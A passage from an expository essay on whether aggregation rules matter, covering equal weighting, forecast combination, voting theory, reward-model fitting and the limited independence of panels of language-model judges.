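Wainer went further than Wilks by comparing how well equal weights and the best possible weights predict an outcome. If the predictors are uncorrelated, an error of γ in the weight on one standardised predictor lowers the explained share of the outcome's variance by γ². If the best weight on a single predictor is 0.9, any weight from 0.8 to 1 lowers that share by at most one percentage point. Wainer's equal weights theorem assumes k uncorrelated predictors, with best weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer calculated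 that using 0.5 for all of them would lower the explained share by less than k/96 on average.

This figure is too low by a factor of two. The average of γ² over that range is 0.25²/3, or 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48. Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, credits the correction to Laughlin. A more awkward problem, found by Rozeboom, is that the assumptions can hold for at most three predictors. Uncorrelated predictors whose weights vary around 0.5 each explain, on average, more than a quarter of the outcome's variance, so four of them would have to explain more than all of it. With three predictors, the best weights explain about 81% of the variance on average and equal weights about 75%. That loss is small, but the theorem doesn't apply to a composite of 20 measures.

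Wainer's better argument is that equal weights avoid estimation errors, which can make predictions of new cases worse. Weights estimated from a sample fit some of its noise, and a few unusual cases can shift them a lot. Wainer reports that Einhorn and Hogarth found that equal weights often predict new cases better than estimated ones and almost never do drastically worse. Einhorn and Hogarth still preferred estimated weights when a large sample showed that the true weights differed. Wainer disagreed, arguing that equal weights lose little even when the best weights are known exactly.

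Rozeboom saw little reason in his results to favour equal weights in applied prediction. He argued more narrowly that an analyst with a fairly large set of reasonably similar measures, and weights that are already roughly right, can round those weights to small whole numbers without noticeably changing the composite. He concluded that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". This helps someone choosing between weights of 0.21 and 0.24, but is much less help in deciding whether research counts three times as much as teaching.

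A composite can also be insensitive to its weights and still be a poor measure. Connolly gives the example of two intelligence tests whose scores both depend partly on reading skill, because test-takers must read the instructions. If two tests correlate at 0.707, each may correlate with true intelligence at 0.84, and their average at about 0.91. But the 0.707 could also come entirely from reading skill, and then no weighting of the two tests would measure intelligence. If reading skill and intelligence contribute equally to every test, averaging more tests makes the composite steadier, but its correlation with intelligence never exceeds 0.707. The formula for two composites uses only the correlations between the measures, so its result is the same whatever produced those correlations.

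### Similar indices, different conclusions

Researchers often build a composite index to use in a further calculation. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, study regressions in which economists use a composite index in place of a variable that nobody can observe directly, such as health or the quality of institutions. The intended model is y = α + βx* + γw + ε, where x* is the unobserved variable and w is another influence, such as income. Millimet and Paloyo prove that no linear index can guarantee correct estimates of both β and γ, even with unlimited data.

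Two very similar indices can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that health alone determines some outcome, and that income correlates with health at 0.5 but has no effect of its own, so its true coefficient is zero. Both variables are standardised. One index equals true health plus unrelated noise with a variance of 0.1. The other equals true health plus 0.2 times income, because some of its components reflect what people can afford. The two indices correlate at 0.94. A regression that uses the noisy index gives income a coefficient of 0.06, because income partly stands in for the health that the index misses. A regression that uses the other index gives income a coefficient of −0.20, which offsets the index's overstatement of rich people's health.

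Millimet and Paloyo tested several standard ways of choosing weights, including equal weights and principal components, on simulated data and on American data relating local public health to the change in the Republican vote share between 2020 and 2024. The conclusions often depended on which weights they used, and even the sign of an estimate could change.

They also distinguish two kinds of measure. Answers to a financial quiz reflect a person's financial literacy, so they must correlate with one another, and one question can replace another. A household's assets, by contrast, make up its wealth. They need not correlate, since a family with a house may or may not have a car, and leaving out an asset changes what the index measures. Wilks's theorem requires positive correlations, so it suits the quiz much better than the assets.

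### The forecast combination puzzle

Unlike many composite scores, forecasts can eventually be checked against an outcome. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to weight two forecasts to minimise the variance of the combined error. If two unbiased forecasts have error variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the covariance of their errors is σ₁₂, the best weight on the first is (σ₂² − σ₁₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂), and the second gets the remainder. In practice, weights estimated from past errors often do no better than a plain average. The economists Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015).

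Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than 50 years of research and report unanimous agreement that simple combinations are hard to beat. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for single-number forecasts. The choice between mean and median also seems to matter little, since some studies favour the mean, others favour the median, and one found no significant difference.

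Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5, and their errors correlate at 0.5. The covariance is 0.61, so the best weight on the first forecast is 0.70, and the combined error has a variance of 0.882. Equal weights give a variance of 0.931, which is only 5.6% higher, and the typical error is 2.7% larger.

Different weights can produce noticeably different forecasts that are almost equally accurate. Here the two combined forecasts differ by 0.196 times the gap between the original forecasts. That gap has a standard deviation of 1.13, so the combined forecasts typically differ by about 0.22, nearly a quarter of the typical error. Accuracy falls only slightly because, at the best weight, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the gap. Moving away from that weight therefore helps about as often as it hurts, and the extra error adds only its square, 0.049, to the variance. Connolly's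 two tests, by contrast, are correlated, so they give nearly the same composite under any weights, whether that composite is accurate or worthless.

Compared with the best weights, equal weights increase the error variance by (σ₂² − σ₁²)² / [4(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)]. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the increase is zero, whatever the correlation. If they are not, a high correlation makes the increase larger. With the same variances of 1 and 1.5 but a correlation of 0.9, equal weights raise the error variance by 22%. The best weights are then 1.35 and −0.35, because the less accurate forecast mostly repeats the other's errors in exaggerated form, so subtracting some of it cancels part of them. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) allows negative weights when combining forecasts of stock returns, but warns that uncertainty in estimating the optimal weights may undermine them.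 So high correlation doesn't make the weights unimportant for forecasts, although it does for measures. Equal weights work well here when the forecasts are similarly accurate.

### What it costs to estimate the weights

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, any weight on the first forecast between 0.50 and 0.89 does at least as well as equal weights. But a forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors, and with ten of them the estimate has a standard error of about 0.26. On average, estimating the weight from T past errors raises the error variance above its minimum by a fraction of about 1/T. Equal weights raise it by 5.6%, so they do better on average until the forecaster has about 18 past errors. The increase from estimation grows with the number of forecasts, m, and is about (m − 1)/T even under favourable conditions, as Elliott and Liao (2025) explain in *Combining Forecasts*.

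Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that this estimation error accounts for the puzzle. They support the argument with simulations and by re-examining a study by Stock and Watson, where they judged the average's advantage too small to matter in practice. They recommend that anyone who estimates weights ignore the covariances and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the example, this gives the first forecast a weight of 0.6, and if the variances are known, ignoring the covariances raises the error variance only 1.3% above the minimum.

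In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues derive the error that estimating the weights adds. If the estimated weight is independent of the two forecasts, the combined error variance rises by the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the gap between the forecasts. If the weight depends on the same data as the forecasts, which is more common, the combination may also be biased even when each forecast is unbiased. The "optimal" combination is then not guaranteed to beat the average, or even the better of the two original forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) responds to the same difficulty by using past errors to correct the combined forecast, which requires less estimation than correcting every forecast in it.

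A difference between two sets of weights can also be too small to detect in practice. In the example, suppose someone knows the best weights exactly and compares their squared errors with those of equal weights over a series of independent forecasts with normally distributed errors. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 280 forecasts to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference, which is 70 years of quarterly economic forecasts.

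Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, show that this problem is general. Two sets of weights have to be "surprisingly disparate" before a test is likely to tell them apart, because uncertainty in the underlying forecasting models obscures the effect of the weights. In one simulation, where the best weight was 0.25, a test of whether the estimated optimal combination was more accurate than equal weights detected an improvement less than half the time with fewer than 1,000 observations. Some of the evidence that weights don't matter may therefore come from studies that were too small to detect a difference.

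They trace the problem to the usual procedure of fitting each model separately and then choosing the weights. Fitting the models and the weights together resolved the puzzle in their analysis of daily returns on American shares. Forecasters can do this only if they have access to the models, so it isn't an option for someone combining the published predictions of 30 banks.

### Evidence from professional forecasters

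Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights offer little to begin with. Elliott and Liao tested this using forecasts of American economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. After adjusting for shocks that nobody could have predicted, they found that all pairs of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common had positively correlated errors. In most pairs, the two forecasters were about equally accurate. They then compared equal and estimated weights in 6,648 groups of three forecasters, on quarters not used in the estimation. Equal weights did better in about half the groups.

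Elliott and Liao also generated random patterns of correlation that resembled those in the survey, with equally accurate forecasters, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. In the vast majority of cases, equal weights did less than 5% worse than the best possible weights. For seven forecasters, the gain from the best weights was smaller than the expected loss from estimating them in nearly all cases with 100 past observations, and in 90% of cases with 200. Two hundred quarterly observations take 50 years to collect, and few panels keep the same members for that long.

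The choice can matter even less when more forecasts are combined. In *Averages of Forecasts* (1983), Makridakis and Winkler found that averaging more forecasting methods improved accuracy and made the choice of methods less important. Elliott and Liao prove that if no single pattern of error dominates as the number of forecasts grows, equal weights become as accurate as optimal ones.

### When a plain average does badly

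That condition fails if many of the forecasts are near copies of each other. Elliott and Liao show that, for equally accurate forecasts like those in the survey, the worst case for a plain average is a few independent forecasts plus near duplicates. The best weights are then zero for the duplicates and equal for the rest. The table compares two of their simulations, each with eight forecasts and weights estimated from 100 past observations.

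| Method | Error variance, 7 independent forecasts and 1 redundant | Error variance, 2 independent forecasts and 6 redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 1.143 | 1.500 |
| Plain average | 1.156 | 1.735 |
| Estimated weights | 1.230 | 1.614 |
| Average of the best-performing subset | 1.214 | 1.530 |

The plain average beats the estimated weights when only one forecast is redundant, but clearly loses to them when six are. With six redundant forecasts, searching past data for the best subset to average also works well, because it only involves choosing which forecasts to include. Panels of AI judges can have the same kind of redundancy.

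According to Qian and colleagues, averaging forecasts also does badly when one forecast is much better than the rest. In their example, one model captures the true process and the other always predicts the historical average. If the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome have equal variance, averaging the two forecasts gives an error variance 25% higher than the good model alone. The sensible aim in this case is to find the best forecast, which is easier than estimating a full set of optimal weights. They use AFTER, which is designed to match the best single forecast. In their simulations, adding a useless or redundant forecast made the plain average of the forecasts worse and left AFTER almost unaffected.

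Equal weights can look good because the alternatives rely on old data. Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose behaviour changed abruptly every 50 periods. When the methods used the whole history, the plain average beat them all, by 0.5% to 4.7%. When they used only the last 20 observations, AFTER was 4.8% better than the average, while the regression that estimates optimal weights was 64% worse. The choice of method mattered more with the shorter history, which was recent enough to be relevant but too short for the regression to estimate the weights well.

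They also suggest that researchers make the average look more reliable than it is by removing bad forecasts beforehand. To test this, they built 20 forecasting models and varied how many they kept before combining them. This table gives the error of two methods relative to a plain average, in the simulation with unrelated predictors and the least noise.

| Share of models kept | AFTER | Regression for optimal weights |
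|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5% lower | 15.1% higher |
| 40% | 3.4% lower | 5.6% higher |
| 10% | 0.2% lower | 1.7% higher |

The choice of method makes a difference of about 20 percentage points with the top 80% of the models, but only about two points with the top 10%, which is just two models. A study that begins after this kind of screening will find that the weights hardly matter, although the screening has already given most of the forecasts a weight of zero. Parties screen candidates in a similar way before elections.

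## The case that the rule still matters

Those who think the rule matters can accept the high rates of agreement between rules. They object that these rates count every case equally and leave out much of what a rule does. They start from a set of theorems about problems that no rule can avoid.

### What the theorems prove

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that when voters rank three or more options, the only rule that turns their rankings into a collective ranking and meets three conditions is a dictatorship, which follows one fixed voter whatever the others prefer. The first condition is that the rule must produce a complete, consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are. The second is that it must rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. The third, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that its order of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two.

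Each of the familiar rules breaks one of the conditions. In the earlier example where 60 voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, Borda puts B ahead of A by 140 points to 120. If the 40 then move C to last place, A leads by 160 to 140, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Head-to-head voting satisfies independence but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to relax independence, and many different rules do so.

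One set of ballots can produce many different rankings under different positional rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Donald Saari developed a geometric theory of these rankings in *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*. With three candidates, let first place earn one point, second place s points and last place none. Each candidate's total is then a straight line in s. Three lines cross at most three times, so changing s can produce at most four rankings without ties. For n candidates the limit is n! − (n−1)!, which is 18 for four candidates and 3,265,920 for ten. Some sets of ballots reach this limit, as Anderson, Camara and Pike (2019) prove by simpler means in *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*.

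Anderson and colleagues give an example with 38 voters and four candidates in which one candidate has no first places but 31 second places, and so wins under Borda but comes last under plurality. They also prove that for any three rankings of four candidates, some set of ballots will produce the first ranking under plurality, the second under Borda and the third under a rule that gives a point to each voter's top two.

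None of these results measures how often rules conflict. A single troublesome profile is enough to make a rule fail one of Arrow's conditions. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, head-to-head voting meets all the conditions except working on every profile. Saari's limit is a maximum, and it counts a swap between ninth and tenth place as a new ranking. In the earlier electorate with groups of 40, 35 and 25, positional rules produce only two strict orders, which are A, C, B if a second place is worth less than a fifth of a first place and B, C, A if it is worth more. In the electorate with groups of 30, 25 and 45, B wins under every positional rule. The theorems do show that no rule can remove the conflict between conditions, so someone has to decide which condition to give up.

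### Rare disagreements can be important ones

The recounts of real elections suggest that different rules give different results mostly in close races. These are the races in which people rely on the rule most, since almost any procedure can settle a landslide.

Those who think the rule seldom matters can reply that a "wrong" winner also does the least harm in a close race. If two candidates have nearly equal support, about as many voters will be pleased with one as with the other. This reply works well for near-ties such as the American Psychological Association's 2007 election, but less well for Burlington, where the eliminated candidate had clear head-to-head leads. Even when two candidates have half the vote each, the choice can have large consequences, because they may govern in opposite ways. But in a true tie, a coin toss would choose between them as well as any voting rule. The rule's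 main advantage there is that the losers have agreed to it in advance.

### Incentives, legitimacy and worst cases

Rules that elect the same candidate when voters are honest can differ in whether voters gain by being dishonest. Suppose 55 voters rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, A, C. Plurality, instant runoff, Borda and head-to-head voting all elect A, so a study that recounted these honest ballots would find perfect agreement. But under Borda, A has 155 points and B has 145, so if just 11 of B's supporters move A to last place, B wins. Under the other three rules, A wins whatever B's supporters do, because a majority ranks A first. If all of B's supporters rank A last and A's supporters respond by ranking B last, Borda elects A with 110 points, but C comes second with 100, even though every voter actually considers C the worst candidate.

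The choice of rule also affects whether people accept the result. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that many voters prefer the rules that help their favourite candidate. They argue that formally justifying the choice of rule makes it harder for a powerful person, such as an incumbent seeking re-election, to change the rules for personal benefit. For AI systems, Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled way of combining feedback to win broader support than an improvised one, which might marginalise some groups and create conflict.

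Rules also differ in how well they protect people from very bad outcomes. In the earlier example of three judges, the mean chose an option that one judge scored at 0.1, and the minimum chose one that everybody scored at 0.6. If such a case came up once in a hundred decisions, the two rules could agree 99% of the time, but using the mean would still leave one person with a very bad outcome in the remaining case.

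Much of this need not depend on which reasonable rule people choose. Any rule announced in advance prevents someone from picking the rule after seeing the ballots, which is a fair answer to the concern about legitimacy. An organisation can also guard against worst cases by adding a safeguard to an ordinary average, such as rejecting any option that someone scores below 0.2, but this is only a partial answer because the safeguard changes the rule. The concern about incentives is harder to dismiss, because recounting ballots under another rule can't show how people would have voted under it.

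### A fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Some standard methods can fail even where everyone agrees. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that fitting a linear reward by the Bradley-Terry method can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. A linear reward is a weighted sum of a response's measured features, so it is a kind of composite. Pareto optimality requires the result to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result is that ranking.

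Suppose ten people compare every pair among four responses. Nine always prefer the more helpful response, and the tenth always prefers the briefer one. The last column gives the reward from a Bradley-Terry fit to their choices.

| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 2.05 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 85 | −0.87 |
| D | 11 | 90 | −0.91 |

D is both more helpful and briefer than C, so all ten people prefer it, but the fitted reward puts C higher. The nine also agree on the ranking A, B, D, C, so the fit violates majority consistency as well. A reward based on helpfulness alone would have satisfied both requirements.

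The best-fitting reward is 0.0243 times helpfulness minus 0.0131 times brevity, even though nobody dislikes brevity. The vote is nine to one for A over B and also for B over C, and under the Bradley-Terry model, equal votes imply equal gaps in reward. But A is only 10 points more helpful than B, while B is 70 points more helpful than C. Brevity differs by 70 points between A and B and by only 5 between B and C, so a negative weight on brevity widens the first gap with little effect on the second. The negative weight also causes an error on C and D, where the model predicts that 49% of people will prefer D. This error adds little to the total loss that the fit minimises, because their rewards are so close.

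Ge and colleagues prove that the failure extends beyond Bradley-Terry to a broad class of convex loss functions. Fitting to each pair's majority preference restores majority consistency, but every linear rule that uses only majority preferences can violate Pareto optimality. They also give a rule that satisfies both requirements whenever each voter's own ranking could come from a linear reward. The rule fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it chooses the response with the most head-to-head wins among those that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference.

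A more flexible reward model may not solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that Pareto optimality can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, given suitable limits on their parameters. The paper treats written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a response could be worse than another on every principle and still get a higher reward.

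Hollender and Kraiczy also find that the choice of comparisons matters. A linear fit satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons have equal length and cover all directions in the feature space evenly. The comparisons in the example are far from even, since helpfulness and brevity conflict in five of the six. Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable in that case. With two groups of voters, majority consistency requires the result to switch from one group's ranking to the other's as soon as the other group exceeds 50% of voters, whereas developers may prefer a compromise.

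Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often this happens on real judgements in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They used data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic, and fitted linear rewards to random samples of 500 groups. The Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, designed to reduce such reversals, reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. The paper scored both methods on the comparisons they had been fitted to, so the gap may be smaller on new statements.

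Defenders of current practice can point out that the linear restriction causes the problem. If the model can assign any reward to each response, the fit gives the Borda order, which respects unanimous preferences. In the example, the Borda totals are 27 for A, 19 for B, 12 for D and 2 for C. Large reward models are also far more flexible than the ones in these proofs, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The Pareto failure therefore looks like a small practical risk, affecting about one unanimous preference in 45 even for a linear model. The reversal of more than a fifth of majority preferences is harder to dismiss, because the resulting ranking differs noticeably from one based on majorities, whichever of the two is better.

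### Moral uncertainty and extreme values

The rule makes a larger difference when someone is unsure which moral view is right. A donor may have to choose between saving lives and raising incomes without knowing how much a life is worth relative to income. One approach is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how plausible the donor finds it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a tool based on this idea that lets users change the rule for combining the delegates' views.

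One rule maximises expected choiceworthiness, the average value that the delegates assign to an option. Maximin chooses the option under which the least satisfied view does best. Approval voting chooses the option that most delegates find acceptable. A simpler alternative is to act on the median of the delegates' moral weights.

The charity evaluator GiveWell commissioned a survey of people similar to those its recommended programmes help. Many valued saving a life very highly compared with raising incomes, and some always chose to save lives, however large the sum of money. Rethink Priorities notes that delegates with such views have very little influence under the median, but could have much more under maximin, expected choiceworthiness or approval voting. It gives no figures for this case, but a small example shows how the rules can give different results.

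Suppose a budget can either save 10 lives or double the incomes of 2,000 people for a year. Saving lives is the better option if a life is worth more than 200 person-years of doubled income. Seven of ten delegates value a life at 134 person-years, which is GiveWell's figure for a child aged five to nine. The other three value it at 10,000.

| Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Median value of a life | All to incomes |
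| Expected choiceworthiness | All to saving lives |
| Maximin, as a share of each delegate's best option | About 75% to saving lives |
| Approval of anything at least half as good as one's best option | All to saving lives |
| Approval of anything at least three quarters as good | All to incomes |

The delegates' median value for a life is 134, and their average is about 3,094. If the three delegates valued a life at a million, the median would stay the same because they would still be above it. Under expected choiceworthiness, those three decide the result alone once their value passes 354, and a single delegate who refused any trade-off would also decide it. If the three valued a life at 190 instead, the result in every row of the table would be to give everything to incomes, except in the first approval row, where all ten delegates would approve both options and tie the vote.

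Maximin and approval voting depend on choices made before the vote. The maximin row measures each delegate's satisfaction as a share of the best that delegate could get. Without that rescaling, maximin would give everything to incomes, because delegates who value life highly are never worse off than the others on the raw scale. The two approval rows compare only the two undivided options and differ only in how good an option must be for a delegate to approve it. The seven value saving lives at 67% of their best option, so they approve it at one threshold but not the other. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue more generally in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views moves moral commitments elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than avoiding them.

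The tool's own results show the same effect of scale. The tool includes a hypothetical fund that raises public awareness of threats to human survival. When Rethink Priorities assumed that the fund would do ten times as much good if it succeeded, the fund became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The larger benefit made no difference under views that give no weight to future people, so the fund still lacked broad approval.

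Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible, using the movement's 2019 survey. Expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI projects. Ranked-choice voting gave everything to shrimp welfare, while approval voting and Nash bargaining spread the money across many causes. In a smaller parliament, half the delegates used GiveWell's weights and the other half also counted the suffering of farmed animals. Maximin gave Heifer International, a charity that provides families with farm animals, less than expected choiceworthiness did.

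These examples can't show how often real donors would face such conflicts, because Rethink Priorities designed its projects to bring out differences between moral views. The rules also agree more when the stakes are similar. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* gives a set of hypothetical health projects roughly the same scale, and both Borda and ranked-choice voting then choose vaccine outreach. Even so, expected choiceworthiness gives a slight majority of the money to vaccines, while maximin shifts money towards antiviral drugs. Extreme survey answers may also be unreliable. Rethink Priorities doubts that they all reflect genuine, consistent preferences, and the numbers alone can't settle whether they do. The median is right to limit the influence of these answers if they are mistakes, but if they are sincere, it leaves three delegates in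 ten with almost no say over how far to favour saving lives.

### Choosing a rule by its consistency

People who can't agree on a rule could use the data to choose one. Berker and colleagues propose randomly splitting the voters into two groups, applying each candidate rule to both groups, and measuring how much the two resulting rankings differ. The difference is the number of pairs ranked in opposite order, plus half the number of pairs tied in either ranking. After many splits, the method selects the rule with the smallest average difference.

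In their example, equal numbers of voters rank the options ABC, ACB and BCA. Plurality gives a clear order, because two thirds of the voters put A first, one third put B first and nobody puts C first. Ranking the options by fewest last places produces a three-way tie, which a random split will break arbitrarily, so the method chooses plurality.

They tested it on 119 proposals for telescope time, each with six to eight reviewer scores. This table shows the average difference over 1,000 splits, as a share of the largest possible difference.

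| Rule for combining scores | Difference between halves |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.364 |
| Geometric mean | 0.369 |
| Median | 0.371 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.371 |
| Maximum | 0.409 |
| Minimum | 0.444 |

The first four rules are almost equally consistent, which fits the view that the choice among ordinary averages seldom matters. The maximum and minimum are less consistent because each depends on a single reviewer. All six differences are large, so a proposal's outcome depends far more on which reviewers it gets than on which average the organisers use.

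Berker and colleagues also examined 25 American elections held under instant runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave the same full ranking in both halves on every split. That rule varied between elections, and in some, instant runoff was the least consistent. The comparison covers the whole ranking, so some of this inconsistency may concern minor candidates. On artificial data with a known correct ranking, the method picked the rule statistically best suited to recovering it.

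The method has a drawback that recalls Arrow's theorem. Moving an option up some ballots can change which rule the method picks, and the new rule may rank that option lower. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen with any method that treats voters equally and responds symmetrically when every ballot is reversed, though they found such cases rare in practice. Finding the most consistent positional rule is also computationally hard, so they search over a limited number of random splits.

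A consistent rule can still be unfair or inaccurate. A rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues first exclude rules that treat voters or options unequally. Users can also restrict the method to rules that respect unanimous preferences, and its choice will then respect them too. But a rule that reliably ignores the same minority would still score well. A rule that reliably gives a wrong answer would also score well, because a mistake that most voters share will appear in both halves of the voters.

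## The case that agreement reflects shared inputs

Rules can also agree because their inputs repeat one another. If nine analysts all take their inflation forecast from the same newspaper, the mean, the median and a majority vote will return the newspaper's figure, whether or not it is right. On this view, the quality of the result depends mainly on how much independent information goes into the rule, and changing the rule cannot add any.

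### Three reasons why scores correlate

Different people may value the same thing, or different criteria may reward it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of twelve language models that scored essays, the scores for different traits of an essay had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the model. The audit attributes most of the raw correlation to real ability, since students who are good at one aspect of writing tend to be good at others. A halo effect, where a good general impression raises every score, could also produce such correlations. Human raters' scores on one set of essays correlated about as strongly, at 0.54 to 0.74.

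Measures may also record the same thing under different names. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a language model ranked summaries of computer code on five criteria. The rankings for accuracy, adequacy, code context and design pattern each correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while conciseness correlated at only 0.40. A composite of all five may therefore count one measure of content four times and conciseness once. The correlations could also arise because good summaries are good in all four respects, or because the model formed one general impression and scored everything to match.

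Judges may also make the same mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text might both rate an answer as more accurate because its tone is confident.

Aggregation rules can agree because people value the same thing, because some measures duplicate others, or because the inputs share mistakes. The scores look alike in all three cases. If people really do value the same thing, agreement between rules is a good reason to trust the choice. Duplicate measures give one consideration more weight than anyone intended, which an analyst can fix by merging them. Shared mistakes make a wrong answer look well supported, and changing the weights does little to help.

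Consistency statistics cannot distinguish these cases. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a published study for using α, the index of internal consistency for composites, to measure how capable a judge is. The problem is that α also depends on which answers the judge scored. Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires known correct answers.

### The effective number of votes

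The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a correlated panel. Suppose k judges make errors with the same variance, σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

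For nine judges with ρ = 0.391, this is 9/4.128, or about 2.2 votes. A hundred such judges would be worth about 2.5, and no number of them could exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.56. Reducing the correlation helps more than adding judges. At ρ = 0.2, the same nine judges would be worth 3.5 votes.

The figure of 0.391 comes from Kohli, who tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

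On MNLI, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on less than one item. The table lists the five most common vote splits.

| Votes for the two labels chosen | Items | Majority correct | Predicted if judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | about 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
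| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

At least seven models chose the same label on about two thirds of the items. A rule would have to weight the models very unequally to overturn such a vote, so most rules return the same label. But these lopsided majorities were wrong far more often than majorities of independent judges would be.

Kohli then compared majority voting with three alternatives. The first weights each judge by its accuracy on other items. The second, the 1979 Dawid-Skene method, estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. The third gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of others.

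| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Correlation weights | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, majority voting fell 22 percentage points short of the prediction for independent judges, and accuracy weights recovered only 0.2 of those points. Neither accuracy weights nor Dawid-Skene recovered more than 11% of the shortfall on any of the four datasets. Correlation weights recovered 20.6% on RewardBench, a different kind of task in which the judge picks the better of two responses, but they did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli therefore treats them as unstable and leaves them out of the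 11% limit. The best single judge beat every rule on three of the four datasets, but identifying that judge required knowing the correct answers.

Varying the judges' instructions did not make them more independent. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes at about 2.2, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Using only one model from each developer did not help either, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Removing Gemini from the panel raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

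Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the human annotators gave the same answer as the panel. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

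### When the panel contains the right answer

In Kohli's MNLI test, at least one model was right on about 95% of the items. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar but smaller gap when they gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best model on 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

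Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule can recover the missing answers without outside information. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it tested only a plain majority vote, in which a model with 58% accuracy counts as much as one with 90%. Some of the shared failures also came from flawed questions. A few required a document the models did not have, and one included the contradictory option "thirty percent (10%)".

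Smaller panels whose members are closer in quality show the same lack of improvement. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-member juries from its five best judges. The juries' accuracy ranged only from 88.82% to 89.61%, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median answer from three language models matched the wrong answer on 82 of 83 questions that a separate judging model had confidently got wrong. A panel like this would catch few of that model's mistakes.

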